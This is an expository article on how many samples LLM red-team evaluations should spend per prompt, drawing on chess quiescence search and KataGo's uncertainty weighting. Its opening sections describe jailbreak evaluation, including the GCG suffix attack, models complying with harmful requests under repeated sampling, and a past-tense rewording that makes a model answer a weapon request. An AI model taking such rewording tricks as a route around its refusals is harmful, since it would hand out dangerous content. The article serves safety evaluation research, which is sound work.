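# Quiescence search and red-team evaluation: should prompts with unstable responses get more samples?

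## What a red-team evaluation measures, and why samples are limited

A red-team evaluation tests a language model with prompts meant to bring out harmful or forbidden behaviour. Testers send the prompts, collect the responses and score them. The result is usually a single figure, such as the share of harmful requests the model complied with, which researchers use to compare models, attacks and defences.

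Language models generate their responses partly at random, so the figure depends on chance as well as on the model. A model may refuse a request now and give full instructions a minute later. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran harmful prompts repeatedly on four small open models and found that 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, changed label at least once. Most safety tests still run each prompt only once and treat that response as representative of the model's behaviour. A tester who wants more than one response per prompt has to decide how many to collect, and whether every prompt should get the same number.

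### From prompt to score

A tester draws a prompt, such as a request for an email that tricks a bank customer into revealing a password, from a set that is often public. Larsen used 876 requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. The tester's software puts the request in the format the model expects and sends it to the model. A judge then labels the model's response. The judge is usually another language model because, as *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) points out, human annotators cost too much for runs of this size. The tester repeats this process for the other prompts and averages the labels.

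The failure rate can change a good deal depending on what evaluators count as a failure. Larsen's judge sorted responses into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, used a finer set of labels and applied several definitions of failure to the same responses. For Gemma 3N E4B, a small Google model, 5.4% of responses failed when only harmful content counted. The rate rose to 19.5% when Broadwater also counted responses that hedged or partly complied without an explicit refusal.

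### Temperature, seed and the failure rate

The randomness enters while the model is writing. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The software then draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-service system picks one of four next steps. The most likely step has a probability of 87% at temperature 0.5, 64% at temperature 1 and 45% at temperature 2. The probability of the least likely step, denying the request, rises from 0.1% to 7.9% over the same range. Since each token affects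 the ones after it, one unusual draw near the start can turn a refusal into an answer, or the reverse. However, a higher temperature does not always produce more failures. In Broadwater's tests, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B failed on about 8% of responses at temperature 0 and about 3% at 0.8.

The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, and the seed is the number that sets its starting point. The same seed, model, input and numerical conditions produce the same text. At temperature 0 the software makes no draws and always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Results may still vary at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, although testers commonly assume they won't. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) lists rounding errors and the behaviour of low-level GPU routines among the reasons. Larsen ran one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, with five seeds at temperature 0 and got five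 identical texts for only 17.6% of prompts. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), in 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab traced most of this variation to batching, in which a server handles several users' requests together and the size of the group changes the order of the arithmetic. The company removed the variation and got 1,000 identical runs from one model, but throughput fell by about 61.5%.

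Testers of commercial models often cannot control the randomness in responses. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature out of their requests. A user's post in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message in which the service rejects any temperature but the default of 1. Hydari and Iqbal note that setting a seed usually cannot remove the variation that comes from a provider's servers. For these models, repeated sampling is the only way to learn how much the responses vary.

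A red-team evaluation estimates a prompt's failure rate, p, which is the probability that one response to it, under fixed settings, gets a failing label from the judge. Each run gives only a pass or a fail, so if p is 0.3, a tester who runs the prompt once has a 70% chance of recording a pass. A tester who runs it n times and sees k failures can estimate p as k/n, with a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). For a prompt that fails half the time, the standard error is 0.16 after ten runs and 0.05 after a hundred. The formula assumes independent runs, but Broadwater warns that shared server conditions may correlate them, in which case the true uncertainty is larger.

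### Four purposes

How much the imprecision matters depends on what the evaluator is after, and the same responses can serve at least four purposes.

The most familiar goal is *estimating the average*, the mean of p over the whole prompt set. One run per prompt gives an unbiased estimate. Each yes-or-no result is a poor estimate of p for its own prompt, but the errors tend to cancel over many prompts.

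Errors on individual prompts do not cancel when *classifying against a threshold*. The evaluator sets the highest acceptable failure rate, say 1 in 100, and decides for each prompt whether p is above it. A developer might do this to list the prompts to fix before release. Missing a bad prompt and listing a harmless one are both mistakes, and one does not make up for the other.

A tester who only wants to *find a failure* needs one harmful response, as proof that the model can produce it, and can stop as soon as one appears. If each run has probability p of failing, the chance of at least one failure in n runs is 1 − (1−p)^n, so a prompt with p = 0.02 yields a failure within 50 runs about 64% of the time. Longer searches also give the judge more chances to err. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, then 100 harmless responses will produce at least one false alarm about 63% of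 the time. For this reason, Beyer and colleagues recommend checking the successes of many-trial attacks by hand.

The last use is *forecasting deployment*, which means predicting how many failures will occur in public use. Broadwater multiplies the number of queries by the failure rate. For 100,000 queries, this gives about 19,500 failures for Gemma 3N E4B and 7,800 for GPT-OSS-20B, under a broad definition that also counts gibberish. The two models had scored almost the same, 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1, in a shallow test with three runs per prompt. Deeper sampling alone can't explain the contrast, although Broadwater presents it as something deeper sampling uncovered. On the same prompts, averaging three runs instead of a hundred adds noise but doesn't systematically raise the score. The gap between the tests is too wide for noise in 270 responses, even allowing for the half marks that the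 shallow score gives to hedged answers, so something else must have differed, perhaps the scoring. The forecast also assumes that users will send the same mix of requests as the test set. Ordinary requests are far more innocent, so a serious forecast would weight each prompt by how often people send something like it.

### Three meanings of "unstable"

Testers who call a prompt unstable may mean any of three things. *Repeat instability* means that the label flips when the same prompt runs again. *Wording instability* means that it flips when the tester changes the phrasing but not the request. *Being near a threshold* means that p is so close to the acceptable limit that it is hard to tell which side it is on. The three can occur together but need not, as the three invented prompts below illustrate, assuming a limit of 1 failure in 1,000.

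The first prompt asks for the text of a copyrighted song and fails half the time, however the tester phrases it. Two runs of a prompt with failure rate p disagree with probability 2p(1−p), which is greatest at p = 0.5, so this prompt has the maximum repeat instability. Its failure rate is also far above the limit. Two failures in the first five runs would be enough to show this, since a prompt exactly at the limit would produce that many in only about one of every 100,000 sets of five runs.

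In the second case, the model always answers when asked how people used to make some weapon, but always refuses when the same request is in the present tense. Rerunning either version does not reveal this instability, because the response changes only when the wording does.

The third prompt fails 12 times in 10,000, however it is phrased. Twenty runs will give identical labels about 98% of the time, so a tester who looks for flips would call it stable. But its failure rate is slightly over the limit, and it is by far the hardest of the three to classify.

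### Errors that more samples leave in place

Extra runs reduce the chance error in a prompt's estimated failure rate, but many of the problems with safety evaluations have other causes. Beyer and colleagues examined the whole process, from prompt set to judge, and found problems at each stage.

Failure-rate estimates are uncertain partly because prompt sets are small. Common sets contain 100 to 500 prompts, and some papers test on as few as 40. For a model that always gives the same answer to a given prompt and fails on 75 of 150 prompts, Beyer and colleagues calculate a 95% interval of 41.7% to 58.3% for its failure rate on new prompts of the same kind. Rerunning the 150 prompts would not narrow this interval, because all the uncertainty comes from which prompts are in the set.

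Small technical choices also alter what the model receives. Beyer and colleagues attacked Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, under several set-ups that a competent researcher might use, and the attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Without the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, it fell to 47%. The decoding method matters too. Most robustness studies use greedy decoding, but deployed chatbots generally sample, so a model that looks safe under greedy decoding may still fail a significant fraction of the time in use. Taking more samples does not correct for the wrong settings, because it only makes the estimate of p under those settings more precise.

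Judges introduce both systematic and random errors. Across about 5.3 million responses, two widely used judges differed systematically, by up to 25% in the success rates they implied for particular attacks. Larsen found random errors by looking at 154 prompts for which Qwen 2.5 7B had produced the same text five times. The judge gave mixed labels to the identical responses on 9 of them. A tester who saw only the labels would have attributed the differences to the model. Repetition averages out random errors but not systematic ones.

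### What a sample costs

Each sample costs money to generate and to judge. In Broadwater's experiments, each of these steps took about 900 tokens. At the prices Broadwater paid, running 225 prompts three times each would cost about $0.06 per model, and running them 50 times each would cost about $0.95. Hardly anyone would need to limit samples at those prices, but the strongest models cost much more. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. With prompts and responses as long as Broadwater's, generating one response would cost about 1.7 cents, and generating 50 for each of the 225 prompts would cost about $190, excluding judging. The actual cost would probably be higher because users cannot turn off the model's thinking, which adds to the output.

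Creating a prompt can take far more computation than running it. GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters to append to a request, takes 256,000 forward passes through the model for each prompt at its usual settings, according to Beyer and colleagues. Since one forward pass yields one token of ordinary text, the same computation would generate about 500 more responses of 500 tokens each. Testers who use such attacks can therefore rerun a prompt far more easily than they can add a new one. If they have a ready-made list of plain requests, a new prompt takes no more computation than a second run of an old one.

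An evaluation can collect only a limited number of responses, so it has to choose between more prompts and more samples per prompt. Broadwater collected 9,000 responses per model by running 90 prompts 100 times each at temperature 0. The same number of responses could have covered 3,000 prompts three times each, or 9,000 prompts once. Using more prompts reveals kinds of request that a small set would miss, but only repeated sampling can measure the failure rate of any one prompt. Beyer and colleagues argue for larger prompt sets, though they grant that small ones make research faster and that 50 prompts can be enough to demonstrate a large effect.

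Both options so far use uniform allocation, the same number of samples for every prompt. A tester could instead run each prompt a few times and use the labels to decide where the remaining samples go. Chess programmers solved a similar problem long ago with quiescence search, a rule that makes the program look further ahead when a position is in the middle of an exchange. A prompt whose responses flip between safe and unsafe looks like the counterpart of such a position. Should testers move samples from prompts that look settled to prompts whose responses flip, and does the answer hold for all four purposes?

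## How quiescence search works in chess

A chess program chooses a move by looking ahead at its own moves, the opponent's replies, and so on. It cannot look ahead to the end of the game, so it has to stop somewhere and score the position it has reached. Quiescence search is a rule about where it may stop.

### Minimax, the static evaluation and the horizon

In principle a program could play perfectly by following every line of play to checkmate or a draw. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, estimated that there are about 10^120 such lines, so a machine that examined one per microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move. A practical program stops much earlier and applies a static evaluation, a formula that scores a position from its present features. Shannon gave this one as an illustration:

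f = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM

The symbol Δ stands for White's count minus Black's. K, Q, R, B, N and P count kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I count doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are weaknesses, and M is the number of legal moves. A positive score favours White, and a pawn is worth one point. The king's weight of 200 is larger than all the other terms combined, so the formula treats the loss of the king as the loss of the game.

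The program then works backwards from these scores by a procedure called minimax, which assumes that each side picks the move that is best for itself. In Shannon's example White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White chooses the move that leads to +1. In symbols, White looks for

max over White's moves of (min over Black's replies of f)

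and a deeper search adds further layers of max and min. Chess programmers call a move by one side a ply, and they call the depth at which the search stops the horizon.

Programs can skip much of this work without changing the result. In Shannon's example, once the program finds that one move is worth +1 to White and that Black has a reply worth −7 to another, it can ignore Black's remaining replies to that other move. Programmers call this shortcut alpha-beta. *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) puts the average number of legal moves at about 35, which gives about 1.5 million final positions at a depth of four plies. With alpha-beta, a program that always tried the best move first would evaluate only 35² + 35² − 1 = 2,449 of them.

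### Quiet positions

A static evaluation can be badly wrong if the search stops in the middle of an exchange. Shannon warned that a simple formula applies only in "relatively quiescent positions" and gave the exchange of queens as an example. If the search stops after White takes Black's queen but before Black takes White's, White appears to be a queen ahead. Shannon considered adding terms to the formula for exchanges in progress but thought it better to follow the actual moves until the position settles, as human players do.

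Shannon therefore proposed a test, g(P), for whether a position P needs more search. It equals 1 if a less valuable piece attacks a more valuable one, if a piece has more attackers than defenders, or if there is a check on a square that the opponent controls, and 0 otherwise. The program would follow each line until g(P) = 0, but always for at least two moves and never for more than about ten. The minimum makes the program consider some replies even in a calm position, and the maximum stops it from following an endless series of threats.

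To support this uneven depth, Shannon cited the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who had asked chess masters to think aloud. In one experiment, a master examined 16 lines, between half a move and four and a half moves deep, and considered only 44 positions. A program that searched everything three moves deep for each side would have to evaluate about a billion positions, and would stop there even when a king was in check.

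Alan Turing and David Champernowne devised a similar rule at about the same time. They wrote instructions for a chess-playing machine in 1948, and Turing worked through a game by hand. Champernowne recalled, in a passage quoted in ChessBase's *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"*, that they followed captures at least until no further capture was immediately possible. Turing set out a version of the rules in an essay published in 1953, which Jack Copeland reprints from the typescript in *The Essential Turing*. The machine examines every move by White and every reply by Black. Beyond that, it examines only checkmates, recaptures, captures of undefended pieces and captures of a more valuable piece by a less valuable one. Turing called a position "dead" if none of these moves was available, and the machine adds up the pieces only in dead positions.

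### The horizon effect

A program with a fixed horizon can also overlook a loss by delaying it. *Which nodes to search?* (1997), a set of UC Irvine lecture notes by David Eppstein, describes a program that searches seven levels deep and has a knight trapped in a corner. The opponent can capture the knight within those seven levels, but if the program gives up a pawn elsewhere, the opponent uses a move to take it, and the capture of the knight moves past the horizon. The search now shows the loss of a pawn instead of a knight, so the program gives up the pawn. On the next turn it faces the same choice and gives up another, so it can lose more than the knight was worth and then lose the knight as well.

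Hans Berliner named this the horizon effect. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973), he traced it to the interaction between the static evaluation and the rules for ending the search. Anything the evaluation cannot detect at the position where the search stops does not affect the choice of move.

The sample game in Turing's essay contains an early example. Shortly before the end, Turing's machine gives up a rook with check, which delays checkmate by one move. Turing commented on the move, "Heads in the sand!"

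### The algorithm

Modern programs split the work into two stages. The main search considers all kinds of moves down to the horizon. There it calls a quiescence search, which in its simplest form considers only captures:

```
quiesce(position, alpha, beta):
    best = evaluate(position)        # stand pat
    if best >= beta: return best     # cutoff
    alpha = max(alpha, best)

    for each capture in position:
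        next = position after the capture
        value = -quiesce(next, -beta, -alpha)
        best = max(best, value)
        if best >= beta: return best
        alpha = max(alpha, best)

    return best
```

Scores in this version are from the viewpoint of the side to move. A good score for one side is bad for the other, so the sign changes every time the turn passes. Alpha is the score the side to move can already get from other lines. Beta is the highest score the opponent will allow, because the opponent has an alternative earlier in the tree that holds the side to move to that score.

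Quiescence search first evaluates the position as it stands. Programmers call the result the stand-pat score, and it serves as the score for declining all captures. If it is at least beta, the opponent will avoid the position, so the search returns without trying any captures. If it is between alpha and beta, it becomes the new alpha, and a capture must score higher to change the result.

The loop then tries each capture in turn, calling the same procedure for the opponent, who may also decline to capture. If a position has no captures, the procedure returns its static evaluation. The exact score matters only if it lies between alpha and beta, so choosing a move is more like classifying against a threshold than estimating an average.

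The stand-pat score is necessary because players do not have to capture. *The Nature of Minimax Search* (Beal, 1999) gives a position in which White's only capture is a knight taking a pawn, after which a bishop takes the knight. White loses a knight for a pawn, so a search that forces White to capture returns −2. But White would play something else, so the correct score is the static one. Turing's rule already allowed for this by giving a position that was not dead the better of two values, its value after the best capture and its value if left as it was.

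The stand-pat score assumes that the side to move has some quiet move at least as good as doing nothing. For this reason, the Chess Programming Wiki, an online reference for engine programmers, describes the score as a lower bound on the true score. The assumption fails when the side to move is in check, because it must respond. The code in the wiki's *CPW-Engine root* avoids the problem by searching one ply deeper whenever the king is in check, so the quiescence search never starts from such a position.

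### A worked example: the queen takes a pawn

Suppose material is level and White's queen can take a pawn that another pawn defends. The search has already scored one of White's quiet moves at 0. If the evaluation counts only material and the main search stops right after the queen takes the pawn, a program without an extension scores the capture at +1 and chooses it over the quiet move.

With the extension, the main search calls the procedure for Black with alpha at minus infinity and beta at 0. Beta is 0 because White can get a score of 0 from the quiet move. Black is a pawn down, so the stand-pat score is −1. That is below beta, so there is no cutoff, and alpha rises to −1.

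Black now tries taking the queen with the pawn. The procedure calls itself for White, with alpha at 0 and beta at 1. White has won a pawn worth 1 and lost a queen worth 9, so White's stand-pat score is 1 − 9 = −8. If White has no captures, the procedure returns −8. From Black's side this is +8, which is above Black's beta of 0, so the program skips Black's other captures and returns +8. The main search changes the sign and records −8 for White's original capture, so White keeps the quiet move.

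The same procedure accepts a good capture. If nothing defends the pawn, Black has no capture to make and the procedure returns Black's stand-pat score of −1. The capture is then worth +1 to White, and the program prefers it to the quiet move. If Black can take the queen but White can safely recapture, the search goes one capture further and the queen's capture is worth −7 to White. The length of the extension depends on the position, but in each case the program evaluates the exchange only after both sides have had the chance to finish it.

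### Why the extension ends, and what it costs

A search restricted to captures must end because each capture removes a piece. A game starts with 32 pieces and neither side can capture a king, so no line can contain more than 30 captures. Most lines are far shorter, since either side can stop capturing at any point and alpha-beta pruning removes many of the alternatives.

Still, the number of lines can grow quickly when both sides have many captures available, which programmers call a search explosion. In *Quiescence Search Explosions*, the programmer pedrojdm2021 (2022) solved the problem with a guard copied from another engine, Demolito. Below a set depth, the guard replaces further search with the static evaluation plus an estimate of what the exchange will win or lose, unless the king is in check.

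The estimate comes from static exchange evaluation, which adds up the likely captures on a single square without searching the rest of the board. For the queen and the defended pawn, it gives 1 − 9 = −8, so a program can discard the capture without making it. Delta pruning skips a capture if the score would be too low even after winning the piece without losing anything in return. If White is nine points short of alpha, for instance, winning a pawn would still leave the score too low.

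Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, combines several of these methods. *Quiescent Search* (2026), a walk-through of its code, shows the same stand-pat cutoff and recursion as the simple version above. Stockfish numbers the depth 0, −1, −2 and so on, and searches until the position is quiet or it has discarded every capture. It discards captures using static exchange evaluation and a form of delta pruning. After the first two captures in a position, it generally tries only recaptures, promotions and captures that give check. If the king is in check, Stockfish drops the stand-pat score and considers moves that escape the check, including quiet ones.

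Quiescence search accounts for a large part of the total work. According to the *Comprehensive Guide to Stockfish Search Development*, an informal guide for programmers, about 25% of Stockfish's evaluations take place at negative depths, which belong to the quiescence search, and another 55% take place at depths 0 and 1. The quiescence search begins at depth 0, so its share of evaluations is probably above 25%, although the guide doesn't say by how much. Its share of computing time may be different.

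Quiescence search can replace a much larger ordinary search. In early experiments on middle-game positions, Beal found that a capture search was about as reliable as a search of every move four plies deep, which examined about 50 times as many positions. The test suited capture search well because both searches counted only material, which changes only through captures and promotions.

### Where it breaks

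A quiescence search can only resolve problems that show up in the types of moves it searches. Most often, it misses threats that begin with a quiet move. Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*, gives the example of a white bishop that Black's pawns are about to trap. White's program searches three plies and then follows captures. If the bishop retreats at once, Black advances a pawn to attack it, White makes some other move, and the capture search correctly finds that the bishop is lost.

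The program therefore pushes a pawn first, threatening a black knight, and Black takes the pawn. The bishop then makes the same retreat as before, which uses up the last of the three plies. Black should now make the pawn advance that traps the bishop, but the quiescence search skips that move because it is not a capture. The program scores the line as if it had saved the bishop by giving up a pawn.

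On the next turn the threat is still there, and the program may give up a rook for a bishop to delay it again. Berliner had seen programs continue like this for five or six moves and turn a winning position into a hopeless one. Marsland describes a similar case where a program blocks an attack on its queen with one pawn after another. Even an eight-ply search might show the queen as saved, with four pawns lost.

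A deeper horizon helps with only some of these threats. Richard Greenblatt's program of the 1960s extended a promising line by two more plies to check that its advantage lasted. Berliner points out that this exposes a threat that takes one move to carry out, but not one that takes two. He blamed the use of different rules in the main search and the quiescence search. A program can arrange its moves so that a problem the main search would detect falls into the quiescence search, which misses it. Berliner's own program used the same rules for both stages.

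Forks and threats of checkmate cause similar trouble. In a fork, one piece attacks two others at once. The forking move is often quiet, and the capture comes only on the following turn. Turing called the hand-run machine "quite defenceless" against forks, and Marsland still listed both forks and mate threats as weaknesses of quiescence search in 1991.

A program can also score a temporary gain as if it were lasting. Berliner describes a position in which White wants a knight on a central square, but Black can drive it away with a pawn. In a five-ply search, the program exchanges pawns and rooks, then places the knight there on the last ply. No capture changes the material balance, so the program evaluates the position and gives White credit for the well-placed knight, even though Black's next move would drive it away. The quiescence search has settled the material but not the other terms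 in the evaluation, and Berliner argued that a program should settle every term it scores.

The stand-pat score is too high in zugzwang, where every available move harms the side to move. The program treats the value of doing nothing as a lower bound, but chess doesn't allow a player to pass. Beal considers the error acceptable because such positions are a negligible fraction of those that arise in practice and occur mostly late in the game.

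Adding checks to the search would reveal more threats, but the search might then never end. Captures eventually run out because each one removes a piece, but one side may be able to give check indefinitely. The Chess Programming Wiki describes programs that limit this problem by including checks only in the first few plies of the quiescence search.

Even with no limit on checks, a quiescence search would miss some combinations. Berliner gives a 19-ply example from a world champion's play. White gives up a queen with a quiet check and chases the king across the board with more checks. White's ninth move is a small pawn advance that neither captures nor gives check, and checkmate follows on the tenth. A search limited to captures and checks would stop just before the pawn advance.

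### Beal's general version and singular extensions

Quiescence search usually depends on a programmer's list of moves that count as forcing. In 1990 Donald Beal published a version that needs no such list and could apply to other games, and he later included it in *The Nature of Minimax Search*. It uses the null move, in which a player passes. Because passing is rarely the best choice, the score after a pass is normally a lower bound on what the side to move can achieve. The opponent's passes give upper bounds, and the search stops when the lower and upper bounds meet.

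In Beal's procedure the program may try any legal move, but the search after most quiet moves ends quickly. If the evaluation counts only material, a quiet move leaves the score unchanged, so the opponent can pass, the upper and lower bounds meet, and the line ends after a single evaluation. A capture changes the score, so the program has to look for a reply. The procedure therefore produces a capture search without being told to prefer captures.

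Beal then applied the procedure a second time, using the result of the capture search in place of the static evaluation. Any move that changes the outcome of the capture search is then worth searching, including checks, attacks on pieces and moves that defend them. The pawn advance in Berliner's example would qualify, because it lets Black win the bishop on the next move. The second search followed an average of about four of the about 35 legal moves per position.

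Beal tested this version on 300 tactical problems from a book by Fred Reinfeld, after adding the ability to recognise checkmate. It solved 276. Belle, a special-purpose chess machine, had solved 273 with a limit of three minutes per problem. Beal's program solved 273 with a limit equivalent to 12 seconds on Belle, one-fifteenth of Belle's limit. The actual saving in time is uncertain because Beal had no record of how long Belle took on each problem. Beal also acknowledged that good results on tactical problems are relatively easy to get and that the method might do poorly elsewhere.

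The method works less well with a finely graded evaluation. If almost every move changes the score slightly, few lines end early and the search grows too large. Beal's remedy was to limit the depth. When the program has to stop before the bounds meet, it returns a reliable range and a less reliable single value inside it. These ranges can be enough to choose a move, for example when the worst result of one move is at least as good as the best result of every other.

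Beal concluded from this work that a search should spend more of its time in "unstable regions that affect the decision". Beal considers a position stable if several moves lead to the same best score, because an error in the score of one of them does not change the result. If the result depends on one move, a single error can change it.

Singular extensions apply this idea inside the main search. Anantharaman, Campbell and Hsu, who worked on the chess machine Deep Thought, introduced them in the late 1980s. When one move is much better than all the alternatives, the program searches that move more deeply, whether or not it is a capture. Confirming that a move is singular means searching the alternatives too, which would take too much computation at full depth, so the program uses a shallower search to find moves that are probably singular. Beal notes that this version showed a benefit.

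These extensions need their own safeguard, because a long line may contain one singular move after another. To ensure that the search ends, Eppstein's lecture notes for UC Irvine suggest counting each ply as 24 units of depth and never adding back more than 23 for an extension. Every move then uses at least one unit, so even a line extended at every move eventually reaches the horizon.

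## Go, and other rules for deciding where to search further

Available captures are a fair guide to whether a chess position is settled, but a much poorer one in Go, where two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Go programmers found other ways to deal with unfinished fights, and researchers on game search worked out general rules that do not depend on captures. Like quiescence search, these methods help a program choose a move, so their closest counterpart among the purposes of evaluation is still classifying against a threshold.

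### Why a capture search fails in Go

Stones in Go stay where they are placed unless they are captured. A player captures a connected group by occupying the last of its liberties, the empty points next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins, so a program must predict which groups will survive to score a position.

The move that decides whether a group of stones survives often captures nothing. A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty points, known as eyes, because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it. Many groups are one move short of two eyes, so they live if the owner moves first and die if the opponent takes the key point first. The difference may be worth dozens of points, but a search limited to captures would find no moves to try and treat the position as quiet.

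Capturing races cause the same problem. Two groups without eyes surround each other, and each player tries to fill the other's liberties first. If each group has four liberties and they share none, the player to move wins, but captures only on the seventh move.

A ladder can take far longer to resolve. The attacker leaves a stone with a single liberty, the defender extends it to gain a second, and the attacker takes one away again. These moves repeat diagonally across the board. If the ladder reaches the edge, the attacker captures the whole chain, but if it runs into one of the defender's stones, the chain usually escapes. The result can depend on one stone on the far side of the board.

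In Go, a capture search is not even guaranteed to end, because players keep adding stones. In a shape called a ko, the two sides could capture single stones back and forth forever if the rules did not forbid repetition.

Older Go programs handled these problems with local tactical readers. Each reader searched a small area to determine one narrow thing, such as whether Black could capture a certain chain. GNU Go, a free program, had separate readers for capturing a single chain, for the life or death of a larger group and for connecting two groups. It used their results in its evaluation of the whole board. But a reader confined to one fight could miss a move that affected two.

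KataGo, a free program that plays better than human professionals, still uses this idea. It relies on a neural network, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) notes that the network's inputs include a hand-made map of stones that a ladder could capture.

Lecture notes from UC Irvine suggest a version of quiescence search for other games. The program would follow only moves that change the evaluation sharply, let either side pass, and stop when both pass. In Go this works only if the evaluation already detects when a group is in danger, which is the hard part. The notes also propose a second evaluation to measure how complicated a position is, for example by adding up the absolute values of the ordinary evaluation's terms. Their author had not seen anyone try this by 1997.

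### Monte Carlo tree search

A program can also avoid scoring an unfinished position by finishing the game. *The Expected-Outcome Model of Two-Player Games* (Abramson, 1987) proposed that the value of a position is the average result of random play from there. According to *A Deep Dive into Monte Carlo Tree Search*, the first Go programs to use Monte Carlo tree search worked this way, playing random moves to the end, where no fights remain and the score is easy to count. But random players make poor moves. If a group needs one exact reply to survive, it will die in many random games even though any competent player would save it.

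The tree search reduces this problem by concentrating on good moves. In each round, the program follows a path down the tree from the current position, adds a new position at the end, and plays a random game from there. It then adds the result to the running average of every position on the path. Each pass through a position counts as a visit. When the budget runs out, the program normally plays the move with the most visits.

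Modern programs replace the random game with a neural network that estimates the chance of winning. The network also gives each move a prior probability, P, of being worth searching. At each step down the tree, the program picks the move a with the highest value of this expression, which appears in KataGo's documentation:

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √(total visits to all moves) / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average result of the move so far, N(a) is its number of visits, and c sets how much the program explores. Suppose c is 1 and the program has made 100 visits. Move A has an average of 0.55, a prior of 0.6 and 80 visits, so it scores 0.55 + 0.07 = 0.62. Move B has an average of 0.50, a prior of 0.4 and 20 visits, so it scores 0.50 + 0.19 = 0.69. The program visits B next, despite its lower average, because it has examined B less.

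The network brings back the problem that random games had avoided, because its estimate is a static evaluation that the search may apply in the middle of a capturing race.

### How KataGo treats uncertain positions

Since version 1.9.0, released in 2021, KataGo has estimated how wrong its own evaluation is likely to be. During training, the network compares its current evaluation with the search results from the following turns of the same game. The documentation defines the target as a weighted average:

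(1 − λ) · Σ λ^(t′ − t) · (search value at turn t′), summed over turns t′ from t onwards

On a full-size board λ is about 5/6, so the average reaches roughly six turns ahead. The network learns to predict the squared difference between this average and its short-term evaluation. It makes a similar prediction for the score in points.

The predicted error behaves much like a learned test for quiet positions. The developers observed that it is low in calm positions, rises when a fight breaks out and falls once the fight is over. This is close to the measure of complication proposed in the UC Irvine notes, although KataGo learns it from games instead of calculating it from a formula.

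KataGo uses the predicted error to give each evaluation a weight. An uncertain evaluation counts as a fraction of a visit and a very certain one as more than one visit, up to a cap. These weights affect both the average Q and the visit counts in the selection formula.

Uncertain positions therefore get less weight, and as a result they tend to get more search. In the example above, if each visit to B counts as half a visit, B's 20 visits count as 10 and its exploration bonus rises from 0.19 to 0.34. B will keep getting extra visits until its accumulated weight catches up. The total budget stays the same, so other moves get fewer visits. Unlike quiescence search, KataGo can stop searching before the fight is over.

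The same release introduced a second change that responds to instability, making c roughly proportional to the standard deviation of the results below each position. KataGo therefore spreads its visits over more moves when results vary widely, since a move that looks poor may turn out well, and concentrates on the best moves when results barely vary.

Together the two changes made KataGo about 75 Elo points stronger than the previous release, equivalent to scoring about 61% against it. The gain was about 50 points, or a score of about 57%, against the previous release with its constant c tuned as well as possible. The documentation gives no separate figure for uncertainty weighting, so its share of the gain is unknown.

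KataGo's training also favours surprising positions. Half of the training weight is spread equally across all fully searched positions, and the other half goes to those where the search result differed most from the network's first choice of moves. The developers did not correct for the bias this creates, because the network's move probabilities only guide the search. An evaluator estimating an average failure rate could not ignore the bias so easily. *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* describes a related method that uses a measure called the Label Change Rate to select uncertain positions and starts extra training games from them.

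### Searching where the decision could change

A position may be highly unstable and still have no bearing on which move is best. Two general rules take this into account.

David McAllester set out the first of these rules in *Conspiracy numbers for min-max search* (1988). A conspiracy number is the smallest number of leaves, the positions at the ends of the search tree, whose scores would have to change to shift the root's value by a given amount. If it is one, a single bad evaluation could be responsible for the result. McAllester's procedure expands the tree to make this number as large as possible.

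A year later, Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, proposed a rule based on the value of a computation. A search step is useful if it leads the program to choose a better move. In simplified form, its value is

expected (score of the new choice − score of the old choice) − cost of the step

where both scores are the ones the program has after the step. If the step cannot change the choice, the first part is zero and the computation is wasted.

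The invented tree below shows the difference between a volatile leaf and an important one. White chooses between moves A, B and C, and Black then picks the reply with the lowest score. If searching a leaf further could return either of two scores, the two are equally likely.

| White's move | Black's reply | Current score | Score after further search |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 3 | 2.5 or 3.5 |
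| A | A2 | 6 | 6 |
| B | B1 | 2 | 0 or 4 |
| B | B2 | 5 | 5 |
| C | C1 | −4 | −4 |
| C | C2 | 0 | −10 or 10 |

Black's best replies make A worth 3, B worth 2 and C worth −4, so White chooses A. Searching C2 further is pointless, although it is by far the most volatile leaf, because even if its score rises to 10, Black will answer C with C1 and hold White to −4. Alpha-beta would have skipped C2 for this reason if it had searched A and C1 first.

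B1 is the leaf to search. If its score rises to 4, White switches from A to B and gains one point, so the search gains half a point on average, before accounting for the computation it takes. Searching A1 alone gains nothing, because A stays ahead of B whether A1 turns out to be 2.5 or 3.5.

Conspiracy numbers also give C2 lower priority than A1 or B1. A change in either A1 or B1 alone could raise the root's value from 3 to 4, while raising it through C would require both C1 and C2 to change. Conspiracy numbers do not distinguish between A1 and B1, because they count how many leaves must change without measuring how likely each change is.

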